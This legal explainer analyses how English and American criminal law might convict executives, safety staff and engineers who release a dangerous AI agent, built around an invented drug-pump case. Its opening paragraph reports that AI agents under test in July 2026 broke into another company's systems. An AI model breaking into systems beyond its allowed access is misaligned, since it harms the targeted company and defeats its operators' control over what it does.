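# Criminal liability of executives and engineers who release dangerously unsafe AI

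## What does criminal law need before it can convict a person?

A person who decides to build, release or keep running a dangerous AI system may commit a crime by doing so. The possible charges, and whether a prosecutor could prove them, depend partly on older offences such as manslaughter and partly on new offences that legislators have begun to write for AI. This applies to company directors and executives, and to the engineers and safety staff who work under them. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

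For most serious crimes, an English or American prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did something forbidden (conduct), that this caused the harm (causation), and that the defendant had a blameworthy state of mind at the time (mens rea). The prosecutor must prove all three against the same person. This causes much of the difficulty in prosecuting people at AI companies, where one employee may know about the danger and another may take the step that causes the harm.

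### The hospital example

An invented case illustrates these elements. A company sells hospitals an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps without a human approving each one. This agent adjusts how fast pumps infuse drugs into patients. In tests before release, it gave a dangerous dose in 3 of 2,000 simulated cases. The safety lead, who was responsible for judging such results, advised the company in writing to delay the release. An engineer, acting on instructions, removed the software's dose limit. The chief executive approved the release, and two patients died.

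The example leaves open who instructed the engineer, whether the chief executive read the safety lead's advice, and what the board of directors knew. Investigators would start with those questions, and the answers could change who is guilty and of what.

### Acts and failures to act

The conduct needed for a conviction is usually easy to prove. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute issued in 1962 and many states have drawn on, requires a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Approving a release and deleting a dose limit are both acts.

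Under the Code, a failure to act, or omission, can make someone liable only if the statute defining the offence makes it sufficient or some other law imposes a duty to act. A stranger who watches a child drown usually commits no crime, while the child's parent does. English judges have also found duties in contracts and in the creation of a danger. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper left a level crossing open and a train killed a man on a cart. The gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because his job was to shut the gate. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to the next room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and therefore had a duty to do something about it.

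Suppose the two deaths in the hospital example were a week apart, and staff at the company learned of the first but left the agent running. For the second death, a prosecutor could rely on the failure to switch it off as well as on the release, but would have to establish whose failure it was. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, accepts liability for a human supervisor who has a legal duty to monitor an AI system and interrupt it, but doubts that this achieves much unless the supervisor has real control over events. A safety lead who can halt a deployment, and whose contract says so, seems closer to that kind of supervisor than one who can only write memos.

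### Causation

If the offence includes a result such as death, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. The first question is whether the death would have happened anyway. The conduct need not be the only or main cause. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Corporate Manslaughter*, the test for that offence is whether the breach of duty made a "more than minimal contribution" to the death.

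If the fatal doses were above the old limit, the limit would have blocked them, so the engineer's removal of it was a cause of both deaths. If the doses were below the limit, removing it made no difference and is irrelevant to the case, however foolish it was. The chief executive's approval is a cause either way, because no patient would have encountered the agent without it. A nurse who missed an alarm might also be a cause, without relieving anyone else of responsibility.

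Scholars of AI and criminal law are often pessimistic about this element. Sachoulidou describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people design, train, test and monitor a system that nobody can single out the critical mistake, and adds that a system's unpredictability may weaken or break the causal link. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, gives much the same two reasons for doubting that a harmful act by an AI device can always be traced to one person's fault. Both are right about failures that come as a surprise. In the hospital example, however, the failure had turned up in testing, so it is much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Some offences avoid the difficulty by punishing the creation of a danger, whether or not anyone is hurt.

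### The guilty mind

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court listed four states of mind used in criminal law, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. English lawyers use similar terms, with "intent" in place of "purpose", though some of the definitions differ. The Code's definitions are the clearest.

A person acts with intent when he is trying to cause the result, as when an engineer programs an agent to kill a patient he hates. He acts with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain, even if he does not want it, as when an executive ships an agent that she knows will overdose every child on a ward. Under the Code, a person also knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Avoiding the test report is therefore unlikely to protect an executive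 who is already aware that the agent is very probably dangerous.

Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, as when the chief executive reads about the 3 dangerous doses but releases the agent anyway to meet a sales date. Negligence doesn't require that awareness. She would be negligent if she never opened the report, when any competent person in her place would have. The Code reserves criminal negligence for a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The English counterpart is gross negligence, which is carelessness so far below the expected standard that it deserves criminal punishment, even if the person never noticed the risk. Ordinary carelessness generally leads only to a claim for damages. Where an American statute names no mental state, the Code's default is to require at least recklessness.

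Strict liability is the lowest level, where the prosecutor does not have to prove a guilty state of mind for at least one element of the offence. For example, a company could be guilty of selling the agent without a required licence even if it honestly believed it had one. Many such crimes are public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes that protect health or safety and usually carry light penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, some federal offences of this type may require no guilty state of mind at all. Under one American rule, an executive can even be guilty of a violation that she neither took part in nor knew about.

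Recklessness seems a better fit than knowledge even when a product is used so widely that it is practically certain to endanger somebody, because a jury considering recklessness also decides whether the risk was justified. Suppose that hospitals use the agent on 10,000 patients and that real wards resemble the simulations. At a rate of 3 in 2,000, there would be 15 dangerous doses on average, and the chance of there being none is about 3 in 10 million. The chief executive can be practically certain that the agent will endanger somebody, so the Code's definition of knowledge, read literally, might cover her. The same reading might also cover makers of cars and surgical implants, who can forecast injuries from their sales figures, yet few people would call them knowing criminals.

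Both sides could argue that point seriously at trial. Nurses and conventional pumps make mistakes too, and if they made more than the agent did, releasing it could save lives on balance. Sachoulidou discusses a doctrine of permissible risk, under which society accepts the danger that remains in a useful activity after everyone has taken proper precautions. The company in the hospital example could argue this more convincingly if nobody had removed the dose limit.

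Weigend argues that today's machines cannot make free decisions or connect a punishment with anything they did, so the guilty mind has to belong to a human. That person may have known nothing about the particular output that caused the harm. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered a company whose AI system sends investors statements that no employee has checked. It found liability difficult to establish because the employees did not know that the statements were false, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. Likewise, nobody at the hospital or the company chose the two fatal doses. A prosecutor would have to rely on an earlier human decision, most obviously the release, and prove what the person who made it knew or should have known about the risk. Recklessness and gross negligence therefore matter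 more in this field than intent.

### The company and the people in it

People arguing about "holding AI companies liable" tend to confuse three outcomes. A court may order the company to pay damages, convict the company, or convict an individual. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* discusses an example of each from Canada or the United States. Air Canada lost a civil claim over wrong information from its chatbot after unsuccessfully arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Detour Gold, a mining company, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death after cyanide killed an employee. In Arizona, the test driver of an Uber self-driving car pleaded guilty to endangerment after a pedestrian died.

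Damages compensate the victim, and the claimant need only show that the case is more likely true than not. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, objects that damages "only move money between two parties", whereas a conviction condemns the conduct and can support court orders to withdraw a model or reform the company. A convicted company cannot go to prison, so only the conviction of an individual puts a person's liberty at stake.

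To convict a company, a court needs rules of corporate attribution, which determine whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. American federal courts use a broad rule called respondeat superior, under which a company is guilty of a crime if any employee, however junior, commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates that a railroad's managers had granted to shippers. Slabe points out that the quality of a company's safeguards doesn't affect its guilt under this rule. For serious crimes, some states use a narrower rule that requires a senior manager's involvement.

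England started with the opposite approach. Morrison Foerster's *Q&A* on the 2023 reforms dates the old test to 1971. A prosecutor had to show that the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence, which in practice meant someone at or near the board. Even very senior people might not qualify. Fieldfisher's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* describes the failed prosecution of Barclays, in which the court required proof that the executives had "entire autonomy" over the deal, including the final signature. A company was therefore harder to convict the larger it was and the more its managers delegated.

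Parliament has since replaced that approach in two steps. From December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and other listed economic crimes if a "senior manager" committed them while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, repealed that rule and extended the same test to every offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. The chief executive in the hospital example clearly qualifies, the safety lead might, and the engineer almost certainly does not. The section also covers companies incorporated abroad, except for some conduct that takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom.

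This goes further than the American rule in one respect. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the manager need not have meant to benefit the company, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. The firm observed in May 2026 that prosecutors had yet to bring a case under the 2023 version, so the reach of "senior manager" and "apparent authority" is still guesswork.

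Deaths are covered separately by the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities, and the organisation can be guilty even if no individual is. A jury may add together several people's failings, provided that senior management's part was a substantial element in the breach. The sentence is a fine, with a guideline range of £180,000 to £20 million. It is unclear how the 2007 Act fits with section 250. According to the CPS guidance, companies can no longer commit the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter. Yet Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers* suggests that if a head of health and safety commits that offence, the employer may now be guilty of it too. This reading follows the words of section 250, but it would partly reverse the 2007 Act, and a court might well resist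 it.

Respondeat superior and section 250 attribute a person's guilt to the company, but none of these rules makes an officer guilty because the company was convicted. The 2007 Act also bars prosecutors from charging an individual with helping or encouraging corporate manslaughter. An executive can still be charged with gross negligence manslaughter, but the prosecutor must prove every element against her personally and cannot rely on what a colleague knew.

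### Who decides on a release

The division of labour inside a company matters most here. In the hospital example, the safety lead knew the most about the risk but is the least blameworthy, because they advised against the release. The engineer made a physically dangerous change but may have known only that a manager wanted a line of code removed. In England and America, a manager's order is not a defence in itself, though it may help to show that the engineer reasonably believed somebody had checked the change. That argument would look weak if the engineer had seen the test results.

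The chief executive made the decisive choice, so the case against her depends on her state of mind. If she read the memo advising delay, it is evidence of recklessness. If a subordinate reduced that advice to a green tick on a slide, her lawyers will say that she relied on her staff. The prosecutor must then argue negligence instead, on the ground that a competent executive would have asked what the tick was based on. The directors were further from the decision and may have approved a launch date months before anyone ran a test. A charge against them would probably rest on an omission, and it would be difficult to establish a duty that each director personally owed to the patients.

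If the person who told the engineer to remove the limit had also seen the 3 dangerous doses, that one person both had the knowledge and committed the dangerous act. They would be easier to prosecute than anyone else in the company, provided that a written record of the instruction survives.

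## Could releasing dangerous AI be gross negligence manslaughter in England?

A person who releases a dangerous AI system could in principle commit gross negligence manslaughter, the English offence of causing death by a grossly negligent breach of a duty of care. Judges created the offence, and Parliament has never defined it. The leading cases come from hospitals, building sites and restaurants, so a lawyer prosecuting an AI executive would have to argue by analogy. Self-driving vehicles have their own statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

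The modern law begins with *R v Adomako* (1995), in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that his patient's breathing tube had become disconnected. Lord Mackay, in the House of Lords, held that to convict, a jury must find that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. The jury must then decide whether the breach was bad enough to be a crime, given the risk of death. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors had left a patient's infection untreated after an operation. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions and confirmed that the foreseeable risk must be of death, not merely of serious injury.

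*R v Broughton* (2020) contains the current list of elements, as Adams (2021), in *Aspects of Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, explains. The prosecutor must prove that:

1. the defendant owed the victim a duty of care;
2. the defendant negligently breached that duty;
3. there was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach;
4. it was reasonably foreseeable at that time that the breach gave rise to such a risk;
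5. the breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it;
6. the circumstances were so exceptionally bad that they amounted to gross negligence and required criminal punishment.

A "serious" risk is much more than minimal or remote, and an "obvious" one is clear without further investigation. Storey (2021), in *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help*, thinks it pointless to separate the third element, that the risk existed, from the fourth, that it was foreseeable, because nobody can foresee a risk that does not exist. The distinction could still matter for AI, because a company might dispute that failures in a simulation prove a real danger to patients.

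### Duty of care and breach

The duty comes from the ordinary law of negligence, under which people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeably injuring others. A company that sells an AI agent to control drug pumps would almost certainly owe that duty to patients. It is less clear whether its chief executive would owe it personally. In *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that the sole director of a takeaway had to ensure that it had a system for handling allergies. But neither side had argued that his position differed from the company's, and the court declined to confirm that the two were the same. The head of a large AI developer is further removed from the victims than he was, so a prosecutor would stress her personal control over the release.

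A duty can also arise later, as it did for the man with the smouldering mattress in *Miller*. Storey cites *R v Evans* (2009), in which a woman failed to get help for her half-sister after a heroin overdose. The judges held that it is enough if the defendant ought to have known that the situation had become life-threatening. In the hospital example, this could apply to anyone who helped put the agent on the wards and then learned of the first death.

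Disclaimers are unlikely to help the defence. In *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026), a diabetic woman who had signed a waiver of all liability died after she stopped taking insulin at a workshop on slapping and stretching. The Court of Appeal held that the waiver could not prevent a duty of care from arising, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops people from excluding liability for negligently causing death. The same reasoning should apply to an AI company's terms of use. A warning that changed how nurses used the agent would be more useful to the defence, as evidence that the company had taken care.

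The jury decides whether there was a breach by comparing the defendant with a reasonably competent person in the same role. Safety regulations help show what such a person would have done, and a prosecutor would probably use the company's own release policy in the same way.

### How likely must death be?

The tests in the hospital example produced 3 dangerous doses in 2,000 cases, or 0.15%. Not every dangerous dose kills, so it is unclear whether this amounts to a serious risk of death.

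In *Kuddus*, Megan Lee, who was 15, ordered a meal through a website, and her friend typed "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The meal contained peanut protein and she died. Her doctors had considered her allergy mild, so the defence argued that she in particular had faced no serious risk of death. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the relevant risk is the risk to the class of people to whom the defendant owed the duty, in that case customers with nut allergies. A prosecutor in the hospital example would therefore look at the danger to patients on the pumps generally, and would not have to show that these two were unusually vulnerable.

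The judges did not say how large the risk to that class must be, or whether a small risk to each of thousands of people adds up to a serious one. The defence would say that 0.15% is remote for any given patient. The prosecutor would reply that it still means about 15 dangerous doses among 10,000 patients. She could add that death from a nut allergy is also rare, so the law cannot require death to be likely. Neither argument is clearly right, but the prosecution would have a stronger case if the engineers knew that the doses above the deleted limit were large enough to kill.

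### What if the developer skips the test?

If the company never ran the 2,000 simulations, the closest case is *R v Rose* (2017), in which an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly during a routine sight test. The boy died. A proper examination would have revealed swelling of the optic nerve, and surgeons could have saved him. A jury convicted the optometrist of manslaughter. She received a two-year suspended sentence, according to the AOP's *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017).

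The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the Law Gazette's report of the case, a jury must judge the risk by what the defendant knew or should have seen at the time of the breach, not what she would have learned by doing her job properly. A competent optometrist would have realised only that skipping the examination might leave a dangerous condition undetected. The judges feared that a different rule would turn every careless omission of a routine eye or blood test into potential manslaughter. The rule in *Rose* also applies outside medicine, and 2 Hare Court (2017), a London barristers' chambers, notes that the law is the same in health and safety cases.

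The judges had already taken a similar approach in *R v Rudling* (2016), where a GP did not arrange to see a sick boy urgently after a telephone call. They held that being unable to rule out a fatal illness is different from facing a serious and obvious risk of death. By the same logic, a statement in a safety report that a model's developers "cannot rule out" lethal behaviour would not be enough by itself to show such a risk.

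*Rose* therefore seems to favour a developer that skips a test over one that runs it, finds the fault and releases the product anyway. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads the decision as requiring that the risk actually was obvious to the defendant, not merely that it should have been. This reading may overstate the requirement, because the Court of Appeal was stricter with a building company director a year later.

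In *Winterton v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a director's conviction after a two-metre-deep trench with unsupported sides collapsed and killed a labourer. The director managed the site and visited daily, but claimed that he had never seen the trench in a dangerous state. Relying on *Rose*, he argued that the jury should not have considered whether he "should have known" about the danger. The court disagreed because the danger was plain to anyone who looked, without investigation, and the jury could have found that he had deliberately shut his eyes to it.

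A developer that skips a test could therefore still be liable if there were other warning signs, such as a near miss in a pilot study or the same fault in an earlier version. Information it received later would also count against it. The judges in *Winterton* treated the breach as continuing as long as the trench was unsafe, and a company that leaves an unsafe agent running is in much the same position.

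A prosecutor could go further and distinguish *Rose*, because the optometrist did not cause the boy's illness, whereas a developer creates the hazard it fails to test. The breach would then be giving an unproven agent control of drug pumps with no dose limit, which any competent person can see is dangerous without running a simulation. This argument seems persuasive for drug pumps, but much less so for a product such as a writing assistant, which is not obviously lethal before testing.

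### Causation

*Broughton* made deaths caused by inaction harder to prosecute. Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend a psychedelic drug at a festival and stayed with her in nearby woods for hours while her condition deteriorated. An expert put her chance of survival at 90% if medical help had come by 9.10pm. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the other 10% left a realistic possibility that she would have died even with help. Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, compares this to an operation with a 10% death rate, where the patient will probably survive but nobody can be sure.

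Storey argues that the judges set too high a standard, because defence lawyers can nearly always suggest some reason why treatment might have failed. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) also questions the decision. The decision is still the law, and the Court of Appeal cited it in *Xiao* in July 2026.

*Broughton* shouldn't make it much harder to prosecute the chief executive for giving approval or the engineer for deleting the limit, but it might protect people who failed to act. If a director were charged with failing to question the release, the prosecutor might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that questions would have stopped it. For the second death, she would have to show that somebody could have switched the agent off in time, which would be easy if the patient was not yet on the pump but difficult if the overdose had already begun.

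### Bad enough to be a crime

The trial judge in *Misra* told the jury that even very serious mistakes were "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter, and that the conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad". *R v Zaman* (2017) is an example of conduct that qualified. According to Gough Square Chambers, a restaurant owner used cheaper ingredients containing peanuts and for months had no process to protect customers with allergies. One of those customers died, and the owner received six years in prison.

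Critics object that this element is circular because jurors must decide whether the defendant committed a crime by asking whether the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. In *Adomako*, Lord Mackay admitted some circularity but did not think it invalidated the test. He said the question was one of degree for the jury, and a more exact definition would offer only "spurious precision". In *Misra*, the defence also argued that the offence was too uncertain to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the jury decides as a matter of fact whether the negligence was gross, and that if it was, the conduct is criminal, without the jury separately deciding whether it ought to be a crime.

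That answers the logical complaint better than the practical one. In *The road to the dock*, Griffiths and Sanders cite research showing that prosecutors, judges and juries all struggle with the concept. An AI case would probably be harder still. Experienced anaesthetists can tell jurors what a competent anaesthetist does, but there is much less agreement about how a competent executive decides whether to release an AI agent.

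The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the Sentencing Council's *Gross negligence manslaughter* guideline gives a range of 1 to 18 years. According to 2 Hare Court (2018), the starting point is 12 years for very high culpability, 8 for high, 4 for medium and 2 for lower. An earlier note by 2 Hare Court (2018) gives the example of an employer whose long-standing disregard for safety, motivated by cost-cutting, leads to a death as a case in the top category. One rushed release would probably fall into a lower category. The director in *Winterton* received four years.

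### The chief executive, the safety lead and the engineer

If the chief executive read the test results and the memo advising delay, the case against her is strong except on the size of the risk and perhaps on whether she personally owed a duty. *Rose* would not help her, because the company ran the test and she knew the result. A jury would see releasing the agent with the limit removed, to meet a sales date, as rather like Zaman's use of cheap ingredients.

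The chief executive is in a much better position if all she saw was a green tick on a slide. In *Kuddus*, the restaurant's manager had read the note about nuts, but there was no evidence that the director, who was cooking that night, knew of it. The trial judge's directions treated notice to the business as notice to both men. The Court of Appeal quashed the director's conviction because the manager's knowledge could not be attributed to him. Likewise, a prosecutor could not attribute the safety lead's knowledge to the chief executive. Under *Rose*, the prosecutor also could not rely on what she would have learned by asking what the tick was based on, even if a competent executive would have asked. The prosecutor would have to argue that something she did know, such as the removal of the dose limit, was enough on its own to make the danger obvious.

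A safety lead who could only give advice, and who wrote memos against the release, probably did what a reasonable person in that job would do. Storey notes that in *Broughton* the Lord Chief Justice thought it implausible that a man was being grossly negligent while actively seeking help, and the same could be said of this safety lead. A safety lead who could have stopped the release but approved it despite the results would be in a far worse position.

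The case against the engineer depends on what they thought the limit was for. Anyone who works on drug pumps should realise that a dose limit prevents overdoses, but the engineer may have had good reason to think that another safeguard had replaced it. Juries sometimes treat the person who carried out the work more leniently than the one in charge. In *Winterton*, the contractor who dug the trench was also on trial, but the jury convicted only the director of manslaughter.

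### A general-purpose model

Now suppose the company sells a general-purpose model, a customer builds an agent with it, and the agent disables an alarm at a chemical plant. A worker dies. Nobody at the company had considered chemical plants.

Manslaughter would be very hard to prove here. The defendant must owe a duty of care to the actual victim, and a court might hesitate to find a duty to everyone who could be near anything the model might control. Even if it did, the company's staff would have foreseen at most that the model might be lethal in some unknown way. The Court of Appeal held in *Kuddus* that foreseeing only that a risk of death might arise is not enough.

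Deliberate misuse by a user also makes causation harder to prove. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when an adult freely chose to inject it. A developer could similarly argue that a user who decided to kill someone using the model legally caused the death.

These difficulties shrink as the danger becomes more specific. If tests had repeatedly shown the model disabling industrial alarms, the company would know how people could die and roughly who they would be. It could also learn this after release, from a first accident at a plant. For a general-purpose model, the decision to keep it running may therefore be easier to prosecute than the decision to release it.

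### The company and section 37

The Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 would not fill these gaps, because only an organisation can be guilty under it. Parliament passed it to make companies easier to convict, partly by letting a jury add several people's failings together. It would be unfair to imprison one manager for everyone's combined failings, so the Act leaves individuals to be prosecuted for gross negligence manslaughter. Even companies can be hard to convict under the Act. Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal law in healthcare part 1* points out that the more layers an organisation has, the harder it is to identify its senior management and trace their part in a death.

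Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a more practical threat to executives. If a company commits an offence under the Act with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect, the officer is guilty too. Consent means agreeing to what the company did, and connivance means knowing about it and letting it happen. An officer can be guilty through neglect without knowing what the company did. In *R v P* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that it was enough if the circumstances should have prompted the officer to check that safety procedures were in place. The chief executive who accepted a green tick might therefore escape a manslaughter conviction under *Rose* and *Kuddus* but be guilty under section 37.

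The company's own offence would probably be under section 3, which requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. The prosecutor only has to prove that the business exposed people to a risk, not that anyone was hurt. The company must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, which would be difficult if it had deleted a working dose limit. A junior engineer is not an officer under section 37, but section 7 requires every employee to take reasonable care for other people's safety while at work.

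The penalties are much lighter, with a maximum of two years in prison. Kuddus received five months under section 37, and that conviction remained in place after his appeal. The Act's wording fits fairly well with an agent that controls hospital pumps, though a developer could argue that the hospital, not the software company, was running the activity that put patients at risk. That argument would be stronger for a chatbot that people use at home.

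## Could American prosecutors charge manslaughter or reckless endangerment?

American prosecutors could in principle charge a person who releases a dangerous AI system with manslaughter if somebody dies, and with reckless endangerment even if nobody does. Both are mainly state offences, and their definitions vary from state to state. The *Model Penal Code* is still the best guide to them, because 34 states drew on it to some extent when they rewrote their criminal law, according to the foreword to its official edition.

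### The offences

Under section 2.02 of the Code, recklessness requires that the person knew of the risk and that taking it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances he knew about. Negligence requires an equally serious risk. In *People v Formica* (2007), a case about a collapsed trench, a New York court explained that the only difference is whether the defendant was aware of the risk.

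Under Article 210 of the Model Penal Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and negligently causing one is negligent homicide. Under section 211.2, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Pennsylvania's endangerment statute uses the same words. New York has similar offences but divides endangerment into two degrees.

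| Conduct | Model Penal Code | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessly causing death | Manslaughter, up to 10 years | Second-degree manslaughter, up to 15 years |
| Negligently causing death | Negligent homicide, up to 5 years | Criminally negligent homicide, up to 4 years |
| Recklessly endangering others | Reckless endangerment, up to 1 year | Second-degree endangerment, up to 364 days |
| Recklessly creating a grave risk of death, with depraved indifference to human life | No separate offence | First-degree endangerment, up to 7 years |

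New York's second-degree reckless endangerment offence requires a "substantial risk of serious physical injury", which is narrower than the Model Penal Code's "may place". The first-degree offence is much harder to prove because it requires depraved indifference to human life. In *People v. Feingold* (2006), a man tried to kill himself by filling his apartment with gas and caused an explosion that damaged his neighbours' homes. New York's highest court reduced his conviction from first to second degree because the trial judge had not found that he was depravedly indifferent to their lives. An AI executive who had paid for safety testing and safeguards would have a similar argument.

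Prosecutors often charge endangerment alongside homicide after an accident. When a Philadelphia pier collapsed in 2000 and killed three women, its operator eventually pleaded guilty to three counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of endangerment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 owner, operator enter pleas, avoid retrial in collapse* (2007). An endangerment charge can also produce a conviction when the homicide case fails. After a fatal fire in a New York tower, a demolition company was convicted only of second-degree endangerment and three individual defendants were acquitted, according to ABC7 News' *No manslaughter convictions Deutsche Bank blaze*.

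Moriarty found in 2010 that about 60% of states had a general endangerment offence, usually with a maximum sentence of about a year. He considered this too light for conduct that led to death or serious injury. But endangerment may be the only one of these charges available if a release hurt nobody.

### Must the defendant foresee how people will die?

State courts disagree about how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the way people would die. Massachusetts requires very little precision. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), Barnett Welansky controlled the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where a fire killed about 490 people. A sixteen-year-old employee had lit a match to see a light bulb, and an artificial palm tree caught fire. Welansky had been in hospital for twelve days, but he had set up the system that trapped his customers, including an order to keep certain doors to the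 street locked. Rescuers found bodies piled behind those doors.

The state's highest court upheld his manslaughter convictions and his sentence of 12 to 15 years. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he caused the fire, because fire is a constant danger in a crowded club. They only had to prove that people died from his reckless disregard for their safety "in the event of fire from any cause". The court also treated a defendant who knew facts that would alert a reasonable person to the danger as if he knew of the danger itself. This goes further than the Code, which counts people as reckless only if they are actually aware of the risk. A Massachusetts jury instruction on a child-abuse offence, *Wantonly or Recklessly Permitting Another to Commit an Assault and Battery* (2011), contains a similar rule.

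New York requires much more. In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980), an explosion at a chewing gum factory killed six workers. The company dusted the gum with magnesium stearate, a powder that can explode if enough of it is in the air and something ignites it. Nine months earlier, the company's insurer had warned that the dust was above the explosive level and had recommended an exhaust system and safer electrical equipment. The managers chose instead to modify the machines so they would no longer need the powder, but they had modified only one by the day of the explosion. A grand jury indicted the company and four of its staff, including the vice-president for manufacturing and the director of safety.

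The New York Court of Appeals dismissed the indictment. It accepted that there was evidence of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" of explosion and that the defendants knew about it. But the prosecution could not prove what had ignited the dust. One expert suggested sparks from a machine breaking apart, and another suggested liquid oxygen that had formed on the machine's cold surfaces. The judges found no evidence that the defendants had foreseen, or should have foreseen, the physical cause. They rejected the prosecutor's argument that the managers would have been guilty even if lightning had ignited the dust.

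This rule can strongly favor defendants. In *People v. Roth*, a worker died in an explosion while using a high-pressure washer, and an appeals court held that the prosecution had not shown that the trigger was foreseeable. According to the dissent, a fire investigator was 99.9% certain that the washer had caused the explosion. The majority upheld the dismissal of the homicide charges and a charge of second-degree endangerment. Dismissing the endangerment charge seems wrong in principle, because endangerment does not require an explosion, so the exact trigger should not matter.

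The Code takes a position between the two states. As Pennsylvania's version shows, the harm does not have to happen exactly as the defendant expected if it is the same kind of harm and is not too remote or accidental. Under that provision, the *Warner-Lambert* prosecutors could have argued that an explosion was the kind of harm the insurer had warned about. Most states have not adopted it.

### The cyanide case

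The cause of the harm was much clearer in the prosecution of the managers of Film Recovery Systems, an Illinois company that used cyanide to extract silver from old X-ray film. Stefan Golab, an employee, died in 1983 after breathing cyanide fumes. Two years later a judge convicted the company's president, plant manager and foreman of murder and sentenced each to 25 years. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Executives Get 25 Years in Worker Death* reported that these were believed to be the first American murder convictions of corporate officials over an employee's death at work.

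Illinois law required proof that the men knew their acts created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm. The judge relied on evidence that workers had complained to all three about feeling ill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Officials Guilty of Murder in Cyanide Death at Plant*. The managers also knew that workers were vomiting, which the labels on the cyanide drums listed as a danger sign. Workers said management had the skull-and-crossbones symbols scraped off some of the drums, according to Time's *Working Them to Death*. The managers could therefore foresee the danger and how it would kill workers.

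An appeals court reversed the convictions in 1990 because the verdicts were inconsistent. The judge had also convicted the men of reckless conduct towards 14 other workers, and their companies of involuntary manslaughter. Illinois law at the time treated knowledge and recklessness as mutually exclusive, so a court could not find both states of mind from the same conduct. The appeals court thought there was enough evidence for a second trial, but the three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in 1993 instead.

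The same problem should not arise under the Code, where proof that a person acted knowingly also establishes recklessness. In a state with the old Illinois rule, a prosecutor who charged an AI executive with both murder and endangerment would need to make clear to the jury that the charges were alternatives. The men also argued that federal workplace safety law barred Illinois from prosecuting them. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in another case in 1989, but AI executives could make a similar one if Congress overrode state AI laws.

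### The hospital example under American law

If the chief executive in the hospital example read about the 3 dangerous doses and released the agent anyway, prosecutors could charge her with manslaughter under the Code. They would have good evidence that she knew of the risk, but would still have to prove that it was substantial and unjustifiable. The missing dose limit matters more than the 0.15% failure rate. Restoring the limit would apparently have cost little and prevented any larger dose, so it is hard to see what justified leaving it out. Murder seems a poor fit, because most patients on the pumps would never receive a dangerous dose and the company was trying to treat them.

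In Massachusetts, the prosecutor could compare the missing dose limit to the locked doors at the Cocoanut Grove. A dose limit and an unlocked door both protect people whatever starts the emergency, so she would not have to explain why the agent chose the fatal doses. In New York, the defence would argue that she must explain that choice. Engineers often cannot say why an AI system produced a particular output, and the defence could compare that unknown reason to the unknown spark in the gum factory.

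The comparison with *Warner-Lambert* is weaker than it looks, because the tests had already produced dangerous doses, whereas the managers in that case had received only a warning that the dust might explode. The chief executive had to foresee an overdose from an agent with no limit, but not the calculation inside the software that led to it. The defence would be stronger if the patients had died in a way that never occurred in testing, for example because the agent stopped a pump when the hospital's network failed.

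If the defendant saw only a green tick, a prosecutor relying on the Code would probably have to charge negligent homicide instead of manslaughter. That charge would be easier to prove than manslaughter in England, where *Rose* prevents prosecutors from relying on what a proper check would have revealed. Massachusetts does not recognise criminal negligence at common law, so a prosecutor there would have to show that facts the defendant already knew, such as the removal of the dose limit, made the danger plain.

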